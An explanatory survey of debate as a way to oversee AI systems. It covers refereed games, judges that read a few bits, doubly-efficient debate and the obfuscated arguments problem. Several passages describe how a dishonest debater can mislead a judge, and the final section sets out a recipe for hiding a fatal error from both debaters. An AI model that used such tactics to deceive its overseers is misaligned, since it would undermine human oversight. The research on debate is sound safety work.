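An older model also lets the judge question debaters separately, but it reaches a smaller class of problems. In a refereed game, the judge exchanges messages with two competing provers, and neither sees the other's messages. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of questions, and exactly those in EXP with polynomially many rounds (reported in Kol and Raz, 2014, *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*).

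The wedding example shows why these games reach only EXP and not, as far as anyone knows, NEXP. Suppose 20 tables are just too few, so every plan seats one quarrelling pair together, but Alice can choose which pair. In a refereed game, she picks a plan at random and Bob has to name a pair without knowing the plan. With $10^{141}$ guests, he has almost no chance of naming the right one. Under cross-examination, he knows the plan before he has to answer, so he can name the right pair.

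Feigenbaum (1998), in the survey *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls the players' ability to randomise their strategies essential to the framework for games with hidden information. An algorithm can find the best random mixtures of strategies in exponential time, even for a game with exponentially many possible courses, which is why refereed games can't solve problems outside EXP.

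This upper limit holds whatever black-box oracle everyone has access to, according to *Class Description*, an online catalogue entry on refereed games. The proof that the games reach all of EXP, however, does not relativise. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* traces that proof to arithmetisation, a form of algebraic rewriting that doesn't work for a person's judgement. Cross-examination does work with a person's judgement, because the judge only has to check one step and can ask a person about it if the question is short enough.

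The table compares the two judges under four sets of rules. The derivations for the exponential-time judge are standard and assume that it flips at most polynomially many coins.

| Rules | Polynomial-time judge | Exponential-time judge |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate, polynomially many messages | PSPACE | EXP |
| Private messages to each debater, polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |
| Alice answers through copies, Bob knows her record | NEXP | NEXP |
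| Both write exponentially many messages in turn | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

In the last row, the debaters write out their exponentially long debate in full, and the judge can look up any position in it. After the debate, Alice writes out the calculation that an exponential-time judge would have done on it, and Bob points to one wrong step. The polynomial-time judge only has to read and check that step. The stronger judge reaches a larger class only in the first row.

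### A judge who reads six bits

The same trick reduces how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* considers a yes-or-no function $f$ of an $n$-bit input $x$. Two all-powerful debaters take turns writing bits, one arguing that $f(x)=1$ and the other that $f(x)=0$. The judge then reads bits one at a time and can choose each one based on what it has read so far. The debate works for $f$ if the debater who is right can always force the correct verdict. The Debate Query Complexity, $DQC(f)$, is the smallest limit on the number of bits the judge reads for which such a debate exists.

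The definition counts only the bits the judge reads, so the debate may be as long as the debaters like. Reading a bit of the question $x$ counts the same as reading a bit of the debate.

Suppose a factory has two production lines and runs if at least one of them works. A line works if it has power and water, each of which can come from a main supply or a backup. That makes eight input bits, each 1 if its supply is on and 0 if it is off. On line A, the main power is on ($x_1 = 1$), the backup power is off ($x_2 = 0$), the main water is off ($x_3 = 0$) and the backup water is on ($x_4 = 1$). Line B has no power ($x_5 = x_6 = 0$), but both its water supplies are on ($x_7 = x_8 = 1$). The factory therefore runs on line A, but Alice claims that it is not running.

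A Boolean circuit is a calculation made of simple steps, called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. This calculation takes seven gates, and Alice writes down a value for each.

| Gate | Meaning | Calculation | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | line A has power | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | line A has water | $x_3$ or $x_4$ | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | line B has power | $x_5$ or $x_6$ | 0 | 0 |
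| 4 | line B has water | $x_7$ or $x_8$ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | line A works | gate 1 and gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | line B works | gate 3 and gate 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | factory runs | gate 5 or gate 6 | 1 | 0 |

Alice must give at least one gate a false value, since seven correct values would give the answer 1. She put the error in gate 2, and the later gates follow correctly from it. Bob points to gate 2, using three bits. The judge reads those three bits, Alice's value of 0 for gate 2, and the inputs $x_3=0$ and $x_4=1$. "Or" applied to 0 and 1 gives 1, so Alice's value is wrong and Bob wins. If the factory really were at a standstill, Alice could write the true values, and any gate Bob pointed to would pass the check.

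The judge has read six bits, which is fewer than the eight bits of the question. In general, for a circuit with $\text{size}(C)$ gates,

$$DQC(f) \le \log_2(\text{size}(C)) + 3.$$

The logarithm counts the bits in Bob's pointer, and the 3 counts the bits for one gate and its two inputs. With a billion gates the judge reads 33 bits, and with a trillion it reads 43. Each additional bit the judge can read doubles the size of the calculation it can oversee.

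*Debate is efficient with your time* also gives a method for shallow circuits, where few gates lie between any input and the answer. The debaters work backwards from the last gate. At an "or" gate, Bob, who argues for 1, picks an input that he says is 1. At an "and" gate, Alice picks one that she says is 0. In the factory, Bob picks line A, Alice picks its water, and Bob picks the backup supply. The judge reads these three choices and then $x_4$, which is 1, so Bob wins after four bits. In general, the judge reads one bit more than the depth of the circuit. That is few bits for three layers of gates, but if a million gates follow one after another, the judge has to read about a million bits.

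### The judge's own calculation, and what "/poly" means

In the 2018 model, the judge reads the whole debate and does a polynomial-time calculation on it. Alice can write out that calculation gate by gate after the debate, and Bob then points to a wrong gate for the judge to check. Because the calculation has polynomially many gates, the judge reads only $O(\log n)$ bits, which is at most a fixed multiple of $\log n$.

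The judge therefore needs much less computing power than the 2018 model gives it. It copies an address and compares one gate with a table of four rows. A judge allowed full polynomial time can settle no more questions. Applying the trick a second time, to the new judge's small calculation, saves nothing and can even require three more bits.

The central theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* makes this an equality:

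$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

The ending "/poly" means that the algorithm receives advice, a polynomially long text, in addition to the question. The advice may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself, like a formula sheet given to everyone who sits the same exam. It doesn't have to be computable. For each length, it could contain one bit that records whether a particular program ever stops, which no algorithm can work out in general. PSPACE/poly therefore contains some functions that no computer can calculate without advice.

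Advice appears in the theorem because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for each length of question. A judge who reads $a \log n$ bits can see at most $n^a$ different sequences of bits. For each sequence, a table can list where the judge looks at each step and its final verdict, and this table is short enough to serve as advice.

The debate also has to be short enough for PSPACE. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits can look at fewer than $2^\ell$ different places across all possible debates. The debaters can drop any round whose bits the judge could never read, because the honest debater can imagine some reply in the missing round and continue from there. So $2^\ell$ rounds are always enough, which is polynomial when $\ell$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$.

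The theorem implies that a judge who reads every word of a polynomially long debate can settle no larger class of functions than one who reads a few dozen bits. But the class allows any constant multiple of $\log n$ bits, so a particular function may still need 40 bits instead of 20.

A larger reading budget matters for functions outside PSPACE/poly, and most functions are outside it. A counting argument that is not in the paper shows this, because there are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits and far fewer judges who read only a few bits. For a million input bits, most functions need a judge who reads all but about twenty of them. Debate lets a judge read so little only because the functions people care about have structure that a short debate can use.

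### Where the figure of twenty bits comes from

A function that depends on all $n$ input bits needs a judge who reads more than $\log_2 n$ bits. Because the function depends on each input bit $x_i$, there are two inputs that differ only in $x_i$ and have opposite answers. If the judge never looks at $x_i$ in any possible debate, the judge can't always be right about both. So the judge must be able to look at each of the $n$ input bits in some debate, but a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can look at fewer than $2^\ell$ different places across all possible debates.

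For a million input bits, $\log_2 n$ is 19.9, so the judge must read at least 20 bits for any function that uses its whole input. *Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that verification takes around 20 queries for a million bits, regardless of how complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. The construction needs 23 queries if the circuit has a million gates and 43 if it has a trillion.

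The number of bits the judge must read also grows with the difficulty of the problem, though slowly. The halving debate about a program with a million bits of memory has a million exchanges, and Alice writes a million bits in each, so the judge's circuit needs at least a trillion gates to take all of them into account. By this method, the judge would have to read at least 43 bits, twice the figure in the paper but still a tiny fraction of the trillion bits Alice writes.

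Nobody can currently prove that any specific problem in NP requires the judge to read many more bits than the minimum. A proof that one of them requires at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits, or about 26 for a million-bit input, would imply that its circuits have at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound proved so far for a specific problem in NP is about $5n$ gates, so such a proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

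Random choices don't help the judge much either. For each position $i$, take two questions that differ only in $x_i$ and have opposite answers. Let Alice argue honestly as if the question were the first, and Bob as if it were the second. The same debate could occur with either question, so only $x_i$ shows who is right. If a judge reads fewer than $\log_2 n - 3$ bits, the positions it might look at, depending on what it has read so far, make up less than an eighth of the total, and it gets at least $\tfrac{7}{16}$ of these cases wrong on average. A randomised judge therefore needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits to keep its error to a third, which is 17 bits when $n$ is a million.

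### A voter who hears a few sound bites

A result from the 1990s at first seems to contradict this minimum. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who hears only a few randomly chosen sound bites of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can work out who won with near certainty. Formally, a polynomial-time judge who flips $O(\log n)$ coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

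Each player writes every move in an error-correcting code, so that any two different moves differ in a large share of their encoded bits. At the end, the player who argues for "yes" adds a specially encoded proof that an ordinary judge, having read the whole debate, would have decided "yes". A false claim then causes errors in many places, so a few random checks are likely to find one. The judge never makes a mistake when the right answer is yes and the "yes" player plays correctly, and is wrong with at most a fixed probability when the right answer is no.

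Condon and colleagues count only the bits of the debate that the judge reads, while DQC also counts the bits of the question. Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones. In Condon and colleagues' model, the judge can count the ones itself and needs no debate, so the count is zero. In DQC, the judge would have to read all million bits to answer alone, and debate reduces the number it reads to about 20.

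In DQC, finding the right place to look also adds to the number of bits the judge reads, but in the older model it doesn't. An address in a polynomially long debate takes about $\log n$ bits in either model. A cross-examining judge reads those bits from Bob's pointer. The 1995 judge instead chooses where to look using $O(\log n)$ coin flips, which don't count as reading.

Whether to count the judge's reading of the question depends on how long the question is compared with the argument about it. A position in a board game may be short while the argument about it is long, and then leaving the position out of the count doesn't distort the result much. But if the question includes a codebase of a million lines, someone who pays an engineer to read it will want to count those lines.

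Reading more of the debate would not increase the judge's power. Condon and colleagues note that with $O(\log n)$ coins, debate stays within PSPACE however many bits the judge reads. Feigenbaum's survey lists several other changes that leave the class at PSPACE, such as replacing one player with random moves.

The format doesn't have to make debates much longer. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* shows how to convert a debate defined by a circuit of $s$ gates into one of nearly the same length, $s$ times a power of $\log s$, that a judge can check by reading a constant number of bits.

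The judge can also read less of the question if it is encoded first. In the protocols of Kol and Raz, the judge looks at a single random point of an algebraic encoding of the input, in which each point depends on the whole input. Two competing provers supply the rest. Kol and Raz give the example of a customer who sends a computation to two rival cloud providers and can trust the result if at least one of them is honest. The customer can calculate the encoded point in nearly linear time, but still has to read the input once.

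These algebraic formats also need the judge's program, which nobody has for a human judge. Cross-examination does not need it for the step that the judge checks directly, which may justify the extra twenty bits.

### Judges with almost no memory

A judge can also be weak by having little memory. *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, studies judges who can remember only a fixed number of bits, however long the question is. These judges read the whole debate once, from start to finish, which can mean reading exponentially many symbols. The results therefore don't contradict the $\log n$ minimum, which applies to how much a judge reads.

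In an open debate, a judge with fixed memory and no coins can settle only the questions it could settle alone. With a fixed number of coin flips, it can settle every question in P. Alice describes the run of a machine that reads the question at $k$ places at once, reporting after every step what the machine sees at each place. The judge can't follow all $k$ places, so it secretly picks one by flipping coins and follows only that one. If Alice lies about any place, the judge has a chance of about $1/k$ of catching her.

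But the chance of catching her is small, so the verdict is not very reliable. With four places, the judge is right with probability at least $\tfrac58$ when the answer is yes and $\tfrac{17}{32}$ when it is no. For open debates, Demirci and colleagues can make the error arbitrarily small only by letting a dishonest Alice keep the judge waiting forever.

If Bob can hide some of his messages from Alice, the same judge can decide problems in EXP instead of only those in P. If she hears nothing from Bob, the judge can decide problems in PSPACE. Alice can't adapt her story to messages she hasn't heard, just as a copy of Alice can't adapt its answer to the half that Bob disputes.

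Letting the judge speak makes an even larger difference. Demirci and colleagues report that Feige and Shamir proved that a judge with fixed memory can settle every problem a computer can solve, if it may question the two debaters privately and has unlimited time. This is far beyond NEXP, which is why Demirci and colleagues chose silent judges. The result is no guide to practice, because no person has unlimited time, but it is the clearest example of how much more the rules can matter than the judge's own abilities.

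### From bits to human judgements

The number of bits read is not a natural measure of a person's effort. Most of the twenty or forty bits are an address, such as "line 40,213", that anyone can read in a second. The judge's decision rests on the other three, and checking one "or" gate is trivial. But the circuit is a calculation that everybody knows in full, and real disputes rarely come in that form.

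The construction also requires the debaters to know every gate of the judge's calculation. Alice writes down the value of each gate, and Bob points to one she got wrong. If the judge is a language model, the debaters may not be able to see its inner workings. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how many bits such a judge has to read and which tasks it could still verify efficiently.

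A human judge has the same problem. If we model the judge as a procedure that consults a person, Alice can write out the procedure's steps and the judge can skip almost all of them. But she can't write out the steps by which the person reaches a judgement. When Bob disputes that judgement, the person has to make it, which means reading everything it depends on. If an engineer needs three pages to decide whether a function does what the customer wanted, the engineer must read three pages rather than three bits. The paper lists human judgement as a further open question. Under these rules, a judge who can settle a larger claim from a short text would be more useful than one who can read more gates.

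The paper also leaves open whether the judge could still decide correctly after reading about $\log n$ bits if both debaters had only polynomial time. In the DQC model, the debaters have unlimited computing power. To settle a PSPACE problem, Alice may have to find the best move among exponentially many lines of argument before the judge reads its first bit. In the factory example, she calculates only seven gates and Bob checks seven. The paper reports no experiments on whether debates between language models need so little reading.

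## Debaters with limited computing power: doubly-efficient debate

The models so far let an honest debater compute anything. In the halving debate about a program with 1,000 bits of memory, honest Alice has to know what the memory contains after $2^{999}$ steps, and no machine will ever run that long. Under this assumption, a protocol can count as sound even if an honest language model could win only by searching through every possible solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate (ICML 2024). "Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater need only modest computing time. The honest debater must still be able to beat a dishonest one with unlimited time.

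Their example is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies, on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher writes a plan and an AI system carries it out:

1. Search the literature for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.
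3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

In the theory, this plan is a program $M$. Steps 3 and 4 are calculations, but whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so $M$ queries the judgement oracle $\mathcal{O}$ to decide it. Let $T$ be the number of small steps needed to carry out the plan once, without any debate, and $S$ the memory this needs in bits. Let $l$ be the length of a query to $\mathcal{O}$, such as the number of pages someone must read to judge whether a study is flawed.

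### Three theorems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by $(P_{\text{time}}, V_{\text{time}}, q)$, where $P_{\text{time}}$ is the honest debaters' computing time, $V_{\text{time}}$ is the computing time of the judge's procedure $V$, and $q$ is the number of queries $V$ makes to $\mathcal{O}$.

| Theorem | Conditions | Honest debaters | Judge's procedure | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
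| 5.1 | fixed replies, open debate | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| 5.3 | fixed replies, cross-examination | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| 6.2 | varying replies, cross-examination, $K$-Lipschitz plan | $O(K^2 T \log T)$ | $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

Under Theorem 5.3, an honest debater needs at most a fixed multiple of $T \log T$ steps, and the judge's procedure needs at most a fixed multiple of $l \log T$ steps. As in Theorem 5.1, the judge's procedure asks people at most one question, however long the plan is. The factor $\log T$ arises because identifying one step out of $T$ takes about $\log T$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. An honest debater therefore needs little more computation than the $T$ steps it takes to do the task.

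The first two theorems have completeness 1 and soundness 0. Theorem 6.2 has completeness $\tfrac35$ and soundness $\tfrac25$.

People answer questions only during training. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the debate still runs after training, but without people. The system then accepts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Halving and pointing

Theorem 5.1 uses the halving debate from the 2018 model, in which Bob keeps picking the half he disputes until one step is left. Here, though, the plan takes $T$ steps, few enough for a real system to run. With a million steps, the debate has 20 rounds. Honest Alice runs the plan once, while honest Bob reruns the whole disputed stretch each round, which takes a million steps in the first round, half a million in the second, and fewer than two million in total. Honest Bob still beats a dishonest Alice, even if she has unlimited computing power.

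However, the judge has to read 20 descriptions of the program's memory, which in the meta-analysis may contain the text of every study the search found. This still takes less time than judging a single debater. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best known method for that case takes time that grows with $S^2$ instead of $S$, and it doesn't relativise.

Theorem 5.3 avoids the memory descriptions altogether by letting the judge read selected parts of the debate:

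1. Alice writes the whole transcript of the plan, one entry per step.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step. If the step is a matter of judgement, a person answers the question.

This is the factory debate from the previous section, with a transcript in place of the gates. To find a wrong entry, Bob carries out the plan himself and looks for the first place where his transcript differs from Alice's. The transcripts match up to that point, so her entry there doesn't follow from what came before it.

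Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and an expert would have to read every line. Under this protocol, a rater sees a few sentences, however long the contract is. But the rater must also read whatever the disputed sentence depends on, which makes $l$ large.

### When people disagree

Both protocols assume that the same question always gets the same reply. In practice, some researchers would call a study flawed and others would not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each reply as random, as if it came from a person picked at random from a large group. The plan's result is then random too, and the right answer is yes if the plan returns yes more than two-thirds of the time.

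Now there is no single correct transcript. As with the weather forecasts in the 2018 model, Alice could choose a plausible outcome at every step and so leave out every study that found no benefit from caffeine. The protocol for Theorem 6.2 prevents this by letting neither debater choose the outcomes.

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1. For one study, she says that a reviewer would find a clear flaw with probability 0.75.
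2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. Say they are 0.62 and 0.85.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part, which gives 0.47.
4. Since 0.47 is not more than 0.75, the entry is 1, and the study counts as flawed.
5. Bob may stop the debate at any step by claiming that Alice's probability is wrong. Otherwise they go on to the next step.

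If Bob stops, the judge asks many people that one question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 0.75, and Bob wins if not. If Bob never stops, the last entry of the transcript determines the winner.

The result of step 3 is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is, whatever the other number is. The copies matter because a debater who heard the opponent's number first could choose their own to get any result they wanted.

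Alice has to predict how many people would think the study is flawed, and Bob has to notice when her prediction is inaccurate. She gains nothing by arguing that the study is flawed.

### How much small errors may matter

Neither Bob nor the judge can measure a share of opinion exactly, so Bob has to let small errors pass. A dishonest Alice can therefore shift every probability in her favour by too little for Bob to stop her, and after a thousand steps these shifts may have changed the answer.

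The effect is the same as carrying out the plan honestly with a slightly different group of reviewers. Call that group $\mathcal{O}'$. The protocol works if replacing $\mathcal{O}$ with $\mathcal{O}'$ hardly changes the final result, and the Lipschitz condition puts a number on "hardly". A plan $M$ is *K-Lipschitz* at $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

$$\sup_x \left|P[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-P[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-P[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

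The right-hand side contains the largest difference between the two oracles on any single question $z$. The left-hand side is the largest resulting difference in the plan's final answer on any input $x$. So if the chance of a yes to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final yes changes by less than $K$ points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics about a population. Suppose that 1,000 people each answer yes or no. One plan estimates the average reply by reporting one randomly chosen person's answer. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the chance of reporting a yes changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, so $K$ is about 1. Another plan reports whether the number of yeses is odd. The same error rate makes its answer wrong 43% of the time, so $K$ is more than 400. They see almost no point in asking for the second statistic,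 since a single mistake reverses it.

For any plan of $T$ steps, $K$ is at most a fixed multiple of $T$. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the theorem saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. For a plan of a million steps, that means well below 1,000.

### Twenty million judgements

The paper gives explicit constants for the protocol. It sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, and when Bob stops the debate the judge draws

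$$r = 192\, d^2 \log 100$$

replies. The logarithm is natural, because the proof uses it to cancel an exponential. With $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and $r$ is about 19.9 million. At one minute per reply, that is about 166 years of full-time work to settle one dispute about one study.

The number is large because the judge has to measure opinion very precisely. Bob wins if the judge's estimate differs from Alice's probability by at least $1/(4d)$, or 0.17 percentage points. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and halving the margin takes four times as many people.

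If people carried out the whole plan once, giving one reply per judgement, they would get the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. The protocol as published therefore saves human work only on plans with more than about 20 million judgements, and a meta-analysis of a few hundred studies has far fewer.

But the constants don't show that noisy judgement needs millions of replies, because the proof is loose in several places. It uses a weak form of a standard inequality, and switching to Hoeffding's sharper version alone reduces the number of replies from 19.9 million to 3.3 million. It also proves a winning probability of about 0.63 when only 0.6 is needed. The squared dependence on precision is harder to remove. Whatever statistics the judge uses, the number of replies needed to tell a share of 50% from a slightly higher one grows with the inverse square of the difference.

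The debaters face a harder version of the same problem. At every step, honest Alice has to predict the share of people who would see a flaw to within $1/(8d)$, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. For a plan with a million steps, the proof has her simulate about 80 million replies per step. A model that can output a probability directly might skip the simulation, but its estimate would still have to be that precise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such accurate predictions may overestimate what the systems can do, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

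*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the accompanying code, confirms that the honest side wins Theorem 6.2's debate often enough. It is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It counts only questions to the oracle, not memory or other computing time. It also takes the random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't cover the exchange between copies. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean version. Irving (2023), announcing the proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

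### What a stronger judge buys

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not compare stronger and weaker judges, but their bounds allow a comparison, starting with which problems debate can settle. By Theorem 5.3, if the researcher supplies a plan, debate can settle every problem that a polynomial-time program can solve by consulting $\mathcal{O}$. Patient people could settle all of these without debaters by carrying out the plan themselves, but debate reduces their work from as many as $T$ judgements to one.

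The protocols cover more problems if Alice may propose the plan. The researcher then asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice supplies a plan and a justification for each part of it. The program $M$ checks every justification and then carries out the plan. Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 show that the two cross-examination protocols still work, with nearly the same bounds, for every problem where people could check a proposed solution with polynomially many judgements. These problems form the class NP, except that the checker may consult $\mathcal{O}$. This class is much smaller than NEXP, which cross-examination reaches when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

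More computing power for the judge's procedure adds almost nothing here, since the procedure only has to check one step. In the conference slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater claims it can reverse the hash function that Bitcoin relies on. The opponent lists inputs on which the attack will fail, and the judge runs the code on them and sees it fail. Under Theorem 5.3, a judge without a computer could settle the same dispute if Alice wrote out the run and Bob pointed to the wrong step.

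A larger reading budget also adds little. With fixed replies, one judgement is enough for a certain verdict, whether the plan has a thousand steps or a billion. *Debate is efficient with your time* reaches a similar conclusion about the number of bits the judge must read. With noisy replies, the judge can use extra reading to repeat the debate, and the majority verdict of about 130 debates is right 99% of the time, compared with 60% for one debate. Or it can handle less stable plans, though a hundred times as many judgements allow only a tenfold larger $K$.

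Agreement among the people who judge helps far more. If at least nine in ten of them give the same reply to every question the plan asks, and the plan follows the majority reply, then every question has a fixed correct reply again and the debaters can use the pointing protocol. If Bob disputes a judgement, the judge asks five people, and the majority of the five differs from the overall majority less than 1% of the time. The judge needs five judgements instead of 20 million, and the plan doesn't need to be Lipschitz. This calculation is not in the paper. It fails where opinion is close to evenly split, and people who agree can still be wrong.

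A larger step size mostly saves work for the debaters. Suppose the meta-analysis has to assess 300 studies. If a statistician can tell in one step whether a study is flawed, the transcript contains 300 judgements. A student might need 40 smaller questions per study, such as whether the researchers assigned participants at random and how many dropped out. The transcript then contains 12,000 judgements, and both debaters have to predict all of them correctly. In either case, a real person answers at most one question if replies are fixed. The statistician's question is probably longer because it involves the whole study, so a larger step can even increase how much that person has to read.

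Replacing the student with the statistician may also change which problems debate can settle, because the class is defined relative to $\mathcal{O}$. If some polynomial-time procedure could reproduce the statistician's verdict on every study by asking only the student, then debate with the student settles everything that debate with the statistician does, but with longer transcripts. If the statistician's verdict depends on experience that no such procedure can capture, then debate with the statistician settles problems that debate with the student cannot, however long the debate is or however much of it the student reads.

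### Questions without a checkable transcript

The main restriction is that there must be a complete transcript of polynomial length that people could have checked step by step, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. They expect that very capable systems may do polynomial-time calculations that have no such transcript.

For example, a neural network might predict exam results from data about students. Anyone could check its multiplications and additions one at a time, but this would show only that the network produced the prediction, not that the prediction is right, because the arithmetic contains no argument about that.

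The 2018 model can handle exponentially long transcripts, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both sides are that powerful in practice, a dishonest debater can quickly produce arguments whose errors the honest one would need exponential time to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask for a model in between, and their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, is an attempt to deal with such hidden errors.

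A commenter on UK AISI's safety case sketch thinks that most important questions fall outside the restriction, such as whether deploying the next AI system, adopting a governance structure or releasing a new technology would have good effects. The commenter argues that answering them would require simulating the world, which is computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut predicts what it will do. The debate therefore couldn't come close to a proof, even if neither debater lied.

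Irving's comments in the same discussion address a different worry, that human judgement is unreliable on some questions, but they also answer most of this one. The computation that debate shortens can combine people with ordinary software. Developers can formalise part of a subject, use human judgement on familiar questions to check that the formal version is right, and then rely on the software for more of the next stage. For example, a forecast of a policy's effects could include a tested economic model, and people would judge only the assumptions.

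Debaters can also argue that a question is beyond what anyone can settle. In Irving's example, people who know only Newton's theory of physics still know the speeds and sizes at which they have tested it. Two debaters can therefore establish that an answer depends on using the theory outside that range, which is easier than establishing the correct theory. The AI systems may know the correct theory, but people can't use it. Irving accepts this loss as long as people don't need perfect answers, as they might in a contest between several AI systems.

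Governments choose policies by collecting evidence about similar ones, listening to arguments and making a judgement, not by simulating the world. Debaters can argue about what a careful panel would conclude after going through all of that evidence, and this question does have a checkable transcript. The panel's conclusion may still be wrong, as any forecast may be. UK AISI argues in a post on systematic human error that the long computation has to withstand people's mistakes, because debate only reaches the same result faster.

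This reply does not answer one part of the objection. An AI system may forecast better than any panel because it has learned from millions of cases, yet be unable to turn what it has learned into an argument. UK AISI's sketch lists translating such knowledge into deductive arguments as an open problem. Under the rules of doubly-efficient debate, the system's forecasting skill counts only to the extent that people would endorse each step. A panel of better forecasters could endorse more of what the system has learned, but letting the same panel judge more steps would not help.

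## Arguments whose errors nobody can find: the obfuscated arguments problem

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument and Bob searches it for the error. The halving debate saves her that work, but Bob has to know which half is false before he has seen inside either. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one containing a fatal error whose location neither debater knows. Whichever part Bob attacks, he almost always leads the judge to a true claim. The judge correctly finds that claim true and awards the debate to Alice, even though her conclusion is false.

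### Debates about icebergs

The finding came out of experiments at OpenAI in which people stood in for AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe the first half-year. Two debaters who understood a question argued before a judge who didn't. One of them honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

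At first the debaters exchanged messages of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. Many workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, because the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the judge towards something else.

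Better judges had not been enough, so Barnes and colleagues changed the rules. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In each round, both debaters made two to four claims within a total of 250 characters and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with one of those objections. Cross-examination reduced ambiguity. Later, debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute. A debater who knew where the opponent's error was would regain those points by reaching it, while one who was only stalling would not.

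Barnes and Christiano also selected judges who reasoned well but had gaps in their physics knowledge, accepting people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to look for flaws in the debate rules, and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

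One kind of failure remained after all these changes. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She knew that without friction both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step contained the error.

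By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence is thin, since they published no error rates and had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written such arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could do it well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see the experiments as a sign that debaters are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. That may be so, but the experiments involved a small group of people and no AI training.

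### Hiding an error from yourself

It may seem odd that Alice can build a faulty argument without knowing where the fault is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She picks a statement that has an even chance of being true and that nobody can check, such as "the $10^{40}$th decimal digit of π is even". Then she makes two claims:

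1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, the bridge is safe.

Together they imply that the bridge is safe. It isn't, so exactly one of them is false. Claim 1 is false if the digit is odd, and claim 2 is false if it is even, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Neither debater knows which claim is false.

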